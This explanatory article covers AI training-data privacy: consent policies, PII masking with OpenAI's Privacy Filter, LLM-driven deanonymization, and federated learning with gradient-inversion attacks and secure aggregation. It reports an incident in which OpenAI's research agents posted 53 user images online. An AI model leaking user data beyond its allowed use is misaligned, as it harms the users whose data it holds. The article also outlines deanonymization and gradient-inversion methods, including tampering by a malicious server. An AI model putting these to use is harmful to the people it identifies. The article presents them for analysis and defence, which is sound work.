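A company may train on less than its policy allows. The researchers also had to interpret vague wording such as "may", and their results are not fully consistent. They list Google as offering a clear way to opt out in their summary table but deny it in their text. If five researchers have trouble getting a consistent answer from these documents, ordinary users are unlikely to do better.

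### Changes since 2025

Anthropic used to be the exception, because an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy* promised not to train on conversations outside limited cases, such as chats flagged for safety review. In August 2025 the company asked users on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. After October 8, they couldn't keep using Claude until they chose. Anyone who agreed also accepted storage for five years instead of 30 days. The change covered only new chats and old ones that users resumed.

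Anthropic describes its new training policy as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classified it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because it allowed training unless the user disabled it. Which description fits depends on whether the screen preselects an answer. If it doesn't, users have to choose, but if the switch is already on, hurried users will agree by pressing a button. Vonk found that Anthropic doesn't publish how the switch is set when a new user first sees it.

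GitHub, which Microsoft owns, followed with its Copilot coding assistant. Since April 24, 2026, it has trained on data from individual Copilot users unless they opt out. The data include accepted suggestions, the code around the cursor, file names and project structure. GitHub promises not to train on private projects "at rest", meaning code that is merely stored, but it can collect code from a private project for training while the owner is using Copilot. Business customers are exempt, and people who had already opted out of an earlier data-collection setting stayed opted out.

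Users can easily miss smaller policy changes. In May 2025, King and colleagues found that Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training. Its FAQ now lists images and files as training data, with identifying details removed. King and colleagues note that companies usually email customers about major changes to the main policy, but not about changes to secondary documents such as this FAQ.

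Agents and connected apps can give AI companies access to text that the user never typed into a chat. If Marta connects her Gmail account to ChatGPT, OpenAI promises not to train on her emails directly, with exceptions for conversations she rates, text she pastes in, and anything that appears in ChatGPT's answers. If she asked for a summary of the hospital's last email, the summary would fall under the third exception unless she had turned training off. Anthropic likewise excludes raw material from connected services such as Google Drive but includes whatever the user copies into the conversation. When Gemini operates an Android app for a user, it takes screenshots, which Google's reviewers may see and Google may use to improve its services while Keep Activity is on. Chats imported from another assistant also count as Gemini activity, so someone who opted out of training at OpenAI could make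 the same conversations available to Google for training by importing them.

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, also lets people opt out of federated training, so those who do nothing may take part. But their phones send only model updates, which Google doesn't log individually, so the default exposes them to much less than an 18-month archive of conversations would.

### What users understand

King and colleagues cite older findings that people rarely read privacy policies or understand them correctly, and that reading all the policies they encounter would take hundreds of hours. People may not understand chatbots' policies any better. Vonk, who works with AI assistants every day, discovered the training switch only while preparing a series of articles about them. People can also mistakenly think they have agreed to training. In November 2025, according to TechSpot, a security company and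 a well-known blogger read Gmail's settings as permission to train AI on users' emails, which Google denied.

Default settings strongly affect what people agree to. Johnson and Goldstein's *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003) describes an online experiment on organ donation. When participants had to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when they had to opt out. When they had to choose with neither answer preselected, 79% agreed. Donating organs after death differs from sharing private chats, so the percentages don't apply to chat data. But the experiment shows why a developer can't treat an unchanged setting as approval, since users who never noticed the setting also leave it unchanged.

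### Competing rules for permission

King and colleagues want lawmakers to require opt-in consent. Someone asking about a diagnosis or a divorce is trying to solve a problem and has little reason to think about model training. With opt-in, people who don't notice the question stay out and can switch training on later. Including someone by mistake is harder to correct, because a model may already have learned from their text. King and colleagues also point out that business customers already have this protection.

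Developers fear that too few people would opt in, and that those who did would differ from the rest. Microsoft argues that diverse conversations help Copilot understand regional languages and cultural references. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) makes a similar case for dialects, local knowledge and humour. Suppose, for example, that 20,000 of a million users write in a regional dialect. If 5% of them opt in, compared with 30% of everyone else, the dialect's share of the training conversations falls from 2% to about 0.3%. The developer could restore the share by using each of those conversations six times as often, but repetition tends to increase memorization, so the 1,000 who opted in would bear more of the privacy risk to help the model serve the other 19,000.

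Opt-out can also produce a biased sample, since people with sensitive problems have the most reason to opt out. Useful gains don't always require a default that covers everyone. GitHub first trained on data from Microsoft's own employees and reported that programmers accepted more of the model's suggestions in several programming languages. The company infers that a wider range of users would help further, which is plausible, but it hasn't published a comparison. Kleine Buening and colleagues got their improvements using WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to a chatbot.

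Notice with an opt-out is easiest to defend when each person's risk is small and everyone benefits. A correction from one user can spare thousands of others the same mistake, and there would be fewer improvements if most people didn't contribute. OpenAI appeals to this idea when it labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues object that the wording is designed to make people feel guilty about refusing. The argument also depends on users seeing the notice and losing nothing else by refusing. Google doesn't meet the second condition, because users who refuse also lose the features it bundles with training.

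EU law provides another basis, called legitimate interest. A company may process personal data without consent if it has a lawful interest, needs the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Those people can then object. At its best, this protects people more than a consent screen does, because the company has to justify the processing even if nobody reads the notice. The weakness is that the company itself first assesses whether it meets these conditions. King and colleagues found that every developer whose policy mentioned EU law relied on legitimate interest. Google relies on it to improve its models with chats, but asks for consent before using audio and video recordings from Gemini Live. It evidently considers opt-in workable for some kinds of training data.

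Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the expectations of the setting in which people shared it. Those expectations cover who sends what, about whom, to whom and under which conditions. Marta gave the assistant her letter so that it could write a note to her manager. Showing the letter to a reviewer or letting a model repeat it to a stranger doesn't fit that purpose. It might be acceptable for a model to learn from thousands of users that people often prefer "medical reasons" to a named illness, if the training method prevented it from retaining any one person's case.

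Contextual integrity explains why one switch for all conversations is too crude. Users have different expectations for a hospital letter and a correction to a cake recipe, yet Marta has to allow or refuse training on both. But expectations about assistants are still forming, and companies influence them. If every provider trains on chats for long enough, users may come to expect it without ever finding it acceptable. Contextual integrity is therefore more useful for identifying a harmful use than for deciding whether a new practice is legitimate.

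### People who never agreed

A user can't consent for everyone they mention. If Marta's sister asks an assistant how to support someone with multiple sclerosis, she may reveal Marta's name and illness. The sister's account settings apply to that conversation, even if Marta has opted out on her own account.

Companies mostly leave it to users to get consent from the other people whose information they share. Google asks people to get permission before including others in a live chat, and Microsoft tells them not to share images of others without consent. Meta excludes private messages between friends and family from training, but in March 2026 it clarified that anyone in a group can share those messages with its AI, and that Meta may then train on them. Naidu (2025) reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's policy also covers what other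 people tell Meta's AI about a user.

Objecting helps only partly. Meta warns on its objection form that it may still process information about people who object or don't use its products, for instance when someone else mentions them in a public post. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* invites people in certain jurisdictions to object and asks for details such as relevant web addresses or examples of the model's output. Marta would struggle to supply these for a private chat she doesn't know exists.

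Agents with access to mail and calendars routinely disclose information about people other than the user. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asks what happens to the data of a user's family and employer when an agent searches an inbox. One email thread can expose a dozen people, only one of whom has seen a consent screen. Improving that screen can't help the others, but protections that act on the text itself can, such as filtering out names or restricting which messages the agent can open.

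### Withdrawal after training

Deleting a conversation can keep it out of future training, as Anthropic promises, but it doesn't always remove every stored copy. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity, because it has disconnected them from the account. OpenAI may also keep deleted chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the user. Removing the link to an account makes it harder for reviewers to identify the user, but also for the company to find and delete the chat on request.

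A trained model is even harder to correct. No single parameter holds Marta's letter, and deleting every copy of the text doesn't undo the changes that training on it made to the model. Anthropic acknowledges that rights to deletion and objection are limited and that acting on requests about its training data can be complex. The most thorough remedy is to retrain without her data, starting from a version of the model that wasn't trained on it. For a large assistant, this is far too expensive to do for each request. A developer can instead leave the text out when training the next model, as long as it doesn't train that model on the old model's answers. Barbero and colleagues showed that training data can pass between models this way.

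Unlearning tries to remove the information from an existing model with less computation than retraining. In their hospital experiments, Szep and colleagues tested only names they hadn't chosen for unlearning, so the results don't show how well it protects a person who has asked for removal. Unlearning did make Li and colleagues' recovery method almost useless, but an auditor would still have to test other attacks before telling Marta that her data was gone.

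Differential privacy can make withdrawal less urgent, because a small user-level epsilon limits what Marta could gain by removing her data later. But differential privacy doesn't delete her stored chats or give her a say in what the model is for, so it can't replace a right to withdraw. At the much larger epsilons some developers accept, the guarantee is too weak to give them much reason to refuse her request.

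### Law and enforcement

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on AI models at the request of the Irish regulator. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, deliberately or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. Consisting of numbers does not by itself make a model anonymous. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to extract the data, so the results of extraction attacks and canary tests are legal evidence.

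The board accepted that legitimate interest can justify training, subject to the usual tests. It matters whether people could reasonably expect the use and whether there are safeguards, such as an easy way to object before training starts. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it or order it to delete part of the dataset or, in serious cases, the model. The opinion does not cover the stricter rules for sensitive data such as health information, for which legitimate interest alone isn't enough. It therefore leaves open how a developer could lawfully train on a letter like Marta's.

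In its opinion, the board gave general guidance and did not rule on any company's plan, but Meta claimed that the opinion had confirmed the legality of its original plan to train on European users' data. After further discussions with the Irish regulator, Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on public posts and on conversations with its AI, and sent users a link to an objection form. A German consumer organisation tried to stop the use of public posts, but in May a court in Cologne refused to grant an injunction.

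The United States has no general federal privacy law, so much depends on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair or deceptive practices. In February 2024 its staff warned companies against quietly rewriting their terms to allow AI training on data people had provided under earlier promises. A visible request that applies only to new conversations carries less legal risk than a retroactive change buried in a policy. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up was closer to the visible request, although resumed chats could include text that users had written under the old rules.

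The FTC has also ordered companies to delete both personal data and the models built from it. King and colleagues list three cases: the photo app Everalbum, the company formerly called Weight Watchers, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. These cases involved facial recognition or children's health data. As of their 2025 study, the FTC had not ordered a large developer of language models to do the same. Deleting a model is a stronger remedy than deleting the data, because the company also loses what it gained from the violation. But if a regulator applied this remedy to a major assistant, millions of users would lose the service.

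## Removing names and identifiers before training

A developer with permission to train on a user's chats can first use software to remove details that identify the user. This takes little effort, and the training itself can stay the same. It protects the user only if the software finds those details and the remaining text doesn't reveal who the user is.

### From stored chat to masked text

Suppose Marta writes, "I'm Marta Lind, patient number 88-4071. Please tell my manager Tom that I need later shifts because of my MS." The developer first separates the chat from her account, so that her login name and email address aren't attached to it. OpenAI (2025) includes this step in an overview of its privacy measures. Software then searches the text for identifying passages and finds the two names and the patient number.

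Next, the software masks what it has found. The message now reads: "I'm PRIVATE_PERSON, patient number ACCOUNT_NUMBER. Please tell my manager PRIVATE_PERSON that I need later shifts because of my MS." A developer can also use invented names and numbers instead of labels. The text then reads more naturally, and a real name that the software missed is hard to tell from the invented ones. But each substitute has to stay the same throughout a conversation, or Tom could have a different name in every message. Finally, people check a sample of the masked chats for anything the software missed.

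Masking also removes useful content. OpenAI's announcement of its masking tool, Privacy Filter, shows a business email before and after masking. The tool removed the names and contact details, but it also removed a product's launch date and a project file number, neither of which obviously identifies anyone.

### How Privacy Filter works

Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a language model that labels text instead of writing it. Anyone can download it, and OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version on its own data. It has 1.5 billion parameters, of which only 50 million are active for any one token, according to its model card, a document describing the model's design and test results (OpenAI, 2026). It can run on a laptop, so a company can filter text without sending it anywhere.

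The filter looks for eight kinds of identifier: names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. For each token, it computes the probabilities of 33 labels. Each kind of identifier has four labels, which mark the token as the beginning, middle or end of an identifier, or as a complete identifier by itself. The remaining label marks the token as not part of any identifier. A second step picks the most probable consistent sequence of labels (an address can't end before it begins, for example). Users can adjust this step to mask more or less text.

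Diagnoses, jobs and employers are not among the eight categories. OpenAI designed the filter to keep context that isn't strongly tied to a person, so "MS" stays in Marta's message.

### How much gets through

Recall is the share of identifiers that a filter finds, and precision is the share of the masked text that was an identifier. On a standard collection of invented texts in six languages, OpenAI measured 98% recall and 94% precision, counted by token. In a separate breakdown by language, recall ranged from 94% for Dutch to 97% for French and Spanish, and precision was about 90%.

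A filter with 97% recall still leaves many identifiers in a large dataset. If a million chats contain three identifiers each, the filter misses 90,000 of the three million. At 90% precision, it also masks about 320,000 harmless passages. The missed identifiers include rare names and numbers that a model can predict only by memorizing them.

The risk to one person also grows with every chat. If Marta's name appears in 20 messages and the filter has a 3% chance of missing it each time, the name has a 46% chance of getting through at least once. This assumes the errors are independent, which they probably aren't, since a filter may consistently catch a common name and miss an unusual one. OpenAI warns that the filter is more likely to miss names that were rare in its training data or follow other naming conventions, so people with such names get less protection.

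Recall also depends heavily on the surrounding words. OpenAI tested about 1,200 short English examples with a clue before the identifier ("This is my home landline number"), a similar number with the clue after it, and 1,200 with the identifier alone:

| Identifier | Recall, clue before | Recall, clue after | Recall, no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
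| Date | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Password or other secret | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| Postal address | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| All eight kinds | 86% | 71% | 58% |

A low score without a clue is understandable, since a ten-digit number could be many things. It is more worrying that the filter missed most addresses even when a clue came before them. The model card is not entirely consistent, because its comparison of languages lists 96% recall for what appear to be the same English examples with the clue first. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

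Medical and legal texts are harder still. On a collection of invented consultations, OpenAI measured the filter's recall at 80%, so it would miss about 600,000 of the three million identifiers. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter independently and found a similar recall of 82% on medical texts and 81% on legal ones. On English financial documents, recall was only 49%, under a stricter rule that counts an identifier as found only if the filter marks exactly the right characters. Recall on the invented consultations rose from 80% to 96% after OpenAI fine-tuned the filter on a tenth of those set aside for training. To get that improvement on real chats, however, a developer needs correctly labelled examples, and usually someone has to read private conversations to produce them.

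Results for other languages differ so much between tests that no single figure is reliable. In OpenAI's broadest comparison, recall was 93% for Portuguese, 89% for Russian, 86% for Arabic and 80% for Hausa. In Uppala's test, Ukrainian scored 0.03 and Farsi 0.04 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, but English scored only 0.40. The test used names from encyclopedic and news text, many of which presumably belong to public figures whom the filter is supposed to leave alone. That could explain why scores were low in general, but not why Ukrainian scored so much lower than English.

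The filter also has trouble when a clue is far from the identifier. In one test, a user announces that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. Recall fell as the distance grew, which OpenAI attributes to a shortage of such examples in training. The model's design probably contributes too, because each of its eight layers connects a token only to the 128 tokens on either side, so a clue more than about 1,000 tokens away can't affect the result.

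OpenAI also disguised identifiers in ways that might occur in real chats. Recall was 67% for numbers written out as words and 63% for identifiers with odd spacing, but 98% for email and web addresses with "dot" written out. The low recall for written-out numbers could matter for voice chats, where a transcript may contain "two six eight" instead of 268.

Human checks can reveal problems like these only if the sample is large and varied enough. If reviewers find 30 missed identifiers among 1,000, the true share is probably between 2% and 4%, or 60,000 to 120,000 of the three million. A language that accounts for one identifier in a thousand would appear about once in that sample, so reviewers would learn almost nothing about how well the filter handles it. Misses are also hard to judge automatically. OpenAI used a larger model to review passages that only the filter had marked, and human reviewers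 agreed with all 100 of the model's decisions they checked. They agreed with only 85% of its decisions on passages that the filter had left unmasked despite a label in the dataset.

### Recognizing people in masked text

A filter that caught every name and identifier would still leave Marta's job, town, illness and working hours. Each detail is harmless alone, but together they could let her manager identify her at once. A small town may have one supermarket with five bakers, and only one of them is likely to have MS.

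This problem is much older than language models. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites a finding from 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth single out about 87% of Americans. It also cites researchers who identified people in Netflix's anonymized film ratings by comparing the ratings with public reviews. Such attacks used to require structured data or a lot of expert work. Language models that can search the web have made them easy to carry out on ordinary text.

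Anthropic provided an unintended test of this method in December 2025 when it published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, with some identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected 24 scientists who had mentioned published work and used a model to search for that work. The model found the exact publication for six of them, for less than $0.50 and in about four minutes per interview. Some had described a thesis, which has only one author. Searching for any list of identifiers would miss such a description, because the account of the project itself identifies the person.

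When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That fairly describes what the redaction achieved. But the interview script for general workers included a promise that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, so some participants may have expected more protection.

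In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarized each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and asked a model with web search to identify the person. It correctly named 226 of them (67%) and was wrong about 25. The attack cost $1 to $4 per person. The model also identified nine of 33 scientists from the Anthropic interviews, though nobody could fully confirm those matches.

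The team built a cheaper procedure for larger numbers of people. One model extracts clues from a person's posts, including interests, passing remarks and writing style. Software then finds the most similar profiles in a database, and a stronger model compares the best candidates and estimates its confidence. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of accepted matches were correct, the procedure linked 45% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models. Matching two halves of a person's activity in Reddit's film communities was harder, and the procedure succeeded only 2.8% of the time.

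Writing style is especially difficult to remove. Someone who never capitalizes sentences has that habit in every chat, and masking individual words won't remove it. A developer could have a model paraphrase all the messages, but that would also erase the natural phrasing that makes users' chats valuable for training.

The success rates above are for people who were unusually easy to find, because the Hacker News users had published their identities and the scientists had published their work. Wen and Li tried to identify the participants in all 1,250 Anthropic interviews, which gives a better idea of the average risk. They confirmed 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number could be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic knows who the participants were.

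To measure the attacks against known answers, Wen and Li also generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages. The five best model setups each named about 47% or 48% of these people. Three open models could name between 15% and 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

The researchers then masked named entities, such as organizations and places, in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify. At least one model still identified the right person in 85.3% of them. This figure covers only people who were identifiable to begin with and counts a success by any of the models, so it doesn't measure the risk for a typical user. It does show that masking protected few of these people. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and halved the models' average accuracy,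 but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

A stranger probably couldn't identify Marta from one masked chat, because she is a baker without a website and a search engine would find little about her. People who already know her are more likely to recognize her. The risk also grows if her chats stay linked, since one may mention her job, another her town and a third her illness. A developer can make these details harder to combine by separating a user's chats from each other as well as from the account. However, this makes user-level differential privacy harder to apply, because the developer has to know which chats belong to the same person.

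### The 53 leaked images

The published Privacy Filter works only on text, so it can't remove identifiers from images. If Marta photographs her hospital letter, her name reaches the developer as part of the picture. Software can recognize printed words and black them out, but a face, a tattoo or the view from a kitchen window can also identify someone.

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its research environment had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. "This is not an appropriate use of this data," the company wrote (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). The links were not publicly listed, and the hosting companies had removed most of the images before the disclosure.

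The images came from accounts that allowed training. *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (Geo News, 2026) says the users had authorized training, but *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) says more precisely that they had not opted out. According to Constantin, OpenAI removes account details before training, then uses a version of Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. The company said it could not link the images back to accounts.

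OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. In *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post, three people familiar with OpenAI's practices warned that such data may still contain identifying details. Oreskovic (2026) calls the stored images "anonymized" in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, but OpenAI warns in its model card against treating Privacy Filter as a guarantee of anonymity.

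Removing the account details prevented a stranger who found one of the images from looking up the owner's account. But it also prevented OpenAI from telling the people affected, or even establishing how many there were, because one person might have uploaded several of the images. If one showed Marta, a neighbour could recognize her, but the company could not warn her. Deletion requests are also hard to fulfil when the company cannot tell which data belongs to the person asking.

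A developer could avoid this by giving each chat or image a random code and storing the list that connects codes to accounts in a separate, tightly guarded system. Staff would open the list only to warn users about a leak or to carry out a deletion request. The list would be a target for intruders and court orders, and as long as it existed, the developer could not truthfully claim that it was unable to identify anyone. These drawbacks seem acceptable for images and medical letters, because people who know the user may recognize whose they are even without the list. The developer could destroy the list when it deletes the training data.

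## Federated learning and secure aggregation on phones

The 53 images could leak because OpenAI held copies of them. Federated learning avoids such copies by leaving the text on users' devices. It suits keyboards because a phone can store what its owner types and check each prediction against the word typed next.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning and its standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google runs federated learning on Android phones.

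A phone that is charging overnight contacts Google's server to take part in training. Tens of thousands of phones may do so at about the same time, and the server picks a few hundred and gives the others a time to try again. The chosen phones download the current model, train it and return their updates for averaging. Between 6% and 10% of them drop out, for instance because someone unplugs them, so the server selects 130% of the number it needs.

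The algorithm has one formula for the phones and one for the server:

On phone k: w_k ← w_k − η × g_k

On the server: w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

w_k is the set of parameters on phone k, which initially match the current model's. g_k is the gradient computed from that phone's text, and η is the learning rate. The phone can repeat its step several times before it sends the result to the server. The server then takes a weighted average of the phones' parameters, where n_k is the number of training examples on phone k and n is the total across all phones in the round.

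As a toy example, take a single parameter that makes the keyboard more likely to suggest the word "shift". It starts at 0.50, and three phones take part:

| Phone | Sentences | Parameter after local training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's | 100 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Ben's | 200 | 0.54 | +0.04 |
| Ana's | 200 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

The new value is (100 × 0.60 + 200 × 0.54 + 200 × 0.47) / 500 = 0.524. Ben's and Ana's phones each count twice as much as Marta's because each holds twice as many sentences.

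Averaging separately trained models can easily produce a useless one. McMahan and colleagues saw this when two models started from different random parameters. When both started from the same parameters, the average was better than either model, so every phone begins a round with the same copy of the model. Letting phones take several training steps per round, rather than one, also reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

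### The first deployments

*Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes an early Gboard model that improved the keyboard's search suggestions. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, 2018) describes a better-known test, in which a model was trained to suggest the next word. The model had 1.4 million parameters and a 10,000-word vocabulary, and took up 1.4 megabytes. The paper compares it with Gboard's existing n-gram model, which relied on counts of short word sequences, and with an identical neural model trained on a server.

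| Model | First suggestion correct, server logs | First suggestion correct, text on phones | First suggestion correct, live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram | 13.0% | 12.5% | 5.24% |
| Neural, trained on a server | 16.5% | 15.0% | 5.76% |
| Neural, federated | 16.4% | 15.8% | 5.82% |

(The live figures are lower because they include times when users opened the keyboard and typed nothing.)

Most of the gain over the n-gram model came from switching to a neural network, since the server-trained version did nearly as well as the federated one. The server version learned from 7.5 billion sentences, but these were short snippets from Google's own apps, typed by people who had agreed to share them. Federated learning matched it without collecting the text, using 600 million sentences from 1.5 million phones, which held fuller text from all kinds of apps. Hard and colleagues caution that the two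 versions used different training procedures, so the small difference between them may not come from the data alone.

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes the simpler system Apple started with, which adjusts a handful of settings instead of training a whole network. For news recommendations, one setting determined how quickly an article's score fades with age. Each phone tried random combinations of settings on articles its owner had opened or ignored, then reported how well each combination predicted those choices. Apple's server then narrowed the range of settings and sent it out for another round. After 42 rounds with 11 settings, users opened 1.87% more articles a day and spent 0.90% more time in the app.

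Apple also tuned about 30 settings that control how speech recognition uses personal data such as contact names. In requests where the phone's personal vocabulary contributed words to the transcript, the error rate fell from 24.4% to 20.1%. These requests were only 3.9% of those made to the assistant, but the general system handled them badly.

An update with a million numbers reveals far more about a user than a score for a few settings, so when Apple added federated training of neural networks, it also encrypted each update and had the phone add noise to it. Apple only includes users who have opted in to its data collection programme, whereas Gboard includes users unless they opt out.

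### Reading words from a keyboard update

McMahan and colleagues warned in a footnote to their original paper that an update can reveal which words someone has typed. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, showed how easily an attacker can recover those words from updates to Gboard's next-word model, which they extracted from the app. Their attacker is an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but examines everything it receives. It has both the model it sent out and the one that a single phone sends back.

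The model has one parameter for each of its 9,502 dictionary words, called a bias, that makes the word more or less likely everywhere. Training raises the bias of words the user typed and lowers the others. For a single training step, the change for a word is:

change = η × (times the user typed the word − times the model expected it)

The second number is the sum of the probabilities the model gave the word at each position. It is close to zero for most words, so a word the user typed even once stands out. Suliman and Leith trained the model on the sentence "learning online is not so private" with a learning rate of 0.001. The biases of those six words each moved by just under 0.001 in one direction, and every other bias moved in the opposite direction. In the toy example, the server could tell from the signs alone that Marta and Ben had typed "shift" and Ana had not.

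To find the order of the words, the researchers used the updated model to generate sentences from only the recovered words. They kept the sentences that were much more probable under the updated model than under the original. This worked best when the phone had gone over its text 50 times or more, but Gboard's phones made a single pass in the experiment by Hard and colleagues. With a single step, the researchers could sometimes still recover good sentences by enlarging the update. The word list is the more realistic danger because they recovered it reliably from sets of 16 to 256 short sentences, however long the phone trained.

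The dictionary gives users some protection because the model replaces every word outside it with the same "unknown" symbol. Marta's patient number would not appear in the list, but the common words around it could still show that she had written about a hospital and her shifts.

### Recovering text from larger models

Early attacks on transformers, the type of network modern assistants use, worked by guessing a text, computing the update it would cause and adjusting the guess until that update matched the real one. Adjusting the guess is difficult because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as the colour of a pixel can. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Chegne and Ma (2025) recovered up to 92.9% of the private text by combining gradual adjustments with a search over whole words. In practical training settings, their recovery rate was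 up to 48.5 points higher than an earlier method's.

*DAGER* (2024) describes a more exact attack. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the gradient of certain layers consists of mixtures of the vectors of the tokens in the training text. If the text has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers, these mixtures fill only part of the available space. The attacker can then test each token in the vocabulary and keep those whose vectors lie in that part.

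This means a larger model can leak more. Llama-2 7B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the attack recovered its training text almost perfectly from batches of up to 128 sequences. On GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 numbers, the attack partly or completely failed with batches of 64 and 128 sequences.

However, the test is fragile. DAGER recovered nothing when Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, added even slight noise to the gradients of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with four billion parameters. Their own attack looks for vectors close to the right part of the space instead of requiring an exact fit. Without noise, it scored 98.8 out of 100 for matching tokens on single 16-token texts and 92.2 on batches of eight. With noise of standard deviation 0.001 on every number, the scores were 71.1 and 19.4.

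Batching therefore protected users much better when combined with noise. How the text was divided also mattered. With 128 tokens in total and less noise, the attack scored 91 on one long text but only 40 on eight short ones. The researchers found that they could add noise of up to about 0.01 during training with little loss of accuracy, ten times the highest level at which they tested the attack. A developer may therefore be able to add enough noise to stop it.

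Many developers fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. This appears safer because the phone sends back far fewer numbers. The DAGER attack works on LoRA only if the number of tokens in the batch is no greater than the matrices' rank, a measure of their size that is usually between 1 and 64.

*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets around this limit by having a malicious server tamper with the model before sending it out. The altered model gives every position in the text a strong numerical mark, so that each column of a LoRA matrix captures the token at one position. The attack recovered 97.8% to 99.8% of tokens from batches of eight texts and 41.6% to 52.2% from batches of 64. The tampering ruins the model's predictions, so anyone checking them would notice. But the attack needs only one round,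 and phones train in the background, when nobody is checking the predictions.

| Attack | Server | Tested on | Result | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suliman and Leith | Honest but curious | Gboard's model, 16 to 256 short sentences | Most dictionary words | Heavy noise on the finished update |
| *DAGER* | Honest but curious | Llama-2 7B, up to 128 texts | Nearly all text | Slight noise, or too many tokens |
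| Kalikman and colleagues | Honest but curious | Gemma 3 4B, one to eight texts | Score of 92 to 99 without noise | Noise combined with larger batches |
| Sami and colleagues | Malicious | RoBERTa, a small older model, with LoRA; 8 to 64 texts | 42% to nearly 100% of tokens | Larger batches, or checks on the model |

An ordinary phone trains on more text than some of these tests used. Gboard's phones averaged about 400 sentences of four words each, or about 1,600 words. The extra text doesn't protect against the simple attack on the keyboard model, but it would make recovering text from a transformer harder.

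### Masks that cancel

The server needs only the sum of the phones' updates, so it never has to see an individual one. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) present a protocol that hides each update by adding random numbers that cancel in the sum.

In the toy example, each phone multiplies its change by its number of sentences. Marta's phone gets 100 × 0.10 = 10, Ben's gets 8 and Ana's gets −6. The server needs the sum, 12, which it divides by 500 sentences to get the average change of 0.024.

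Before sending anything, each pair of phones secretly agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its own number, and the other subtracts it from its own. All sums wrap around at 100, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so −8 becomes 92.

| Phone | Value | Mask shared by Marta and Ben (37) | Mask shared by Marta and Ana (52) | Mask shared by Ben and Ana (21) | Number sent |
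|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's | 10 | +37 | +52 | | 99 |
| Ben's | 8 | −37 | | +21 | 92 |
| Ana's | −6 | | −52 | −21 | 21 |

The server adds 99, 92 and 21 to get 212, which wraps around to 12. It learns nothing from the 99 that Marta's phone sent, because with random masks any number from 0 to 99 was equally likely.

If Ana's phone loses its connection before sending its number, her masks no longer cancel. The server gets 99 + 92 = 191, or 91 after wrapping, instead of the correct 18. To prepare for this, each phone splits the secrets behind its masks into pieces and gives one piece to each of the other phones. If enough phones remain, they can combine their pieces to reveal Ana's masks, 52 and 21, and the server can subtract them.

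With this repair, if Ana's number arrives late, the server would have both the number and her masks, and could work out her value. Each phone therefore adds a second, private mask and shares pieces of that too. The other phones help remove Ana's shared masks if she has dropped out, or her private mask if she has not, but they never reveal both.

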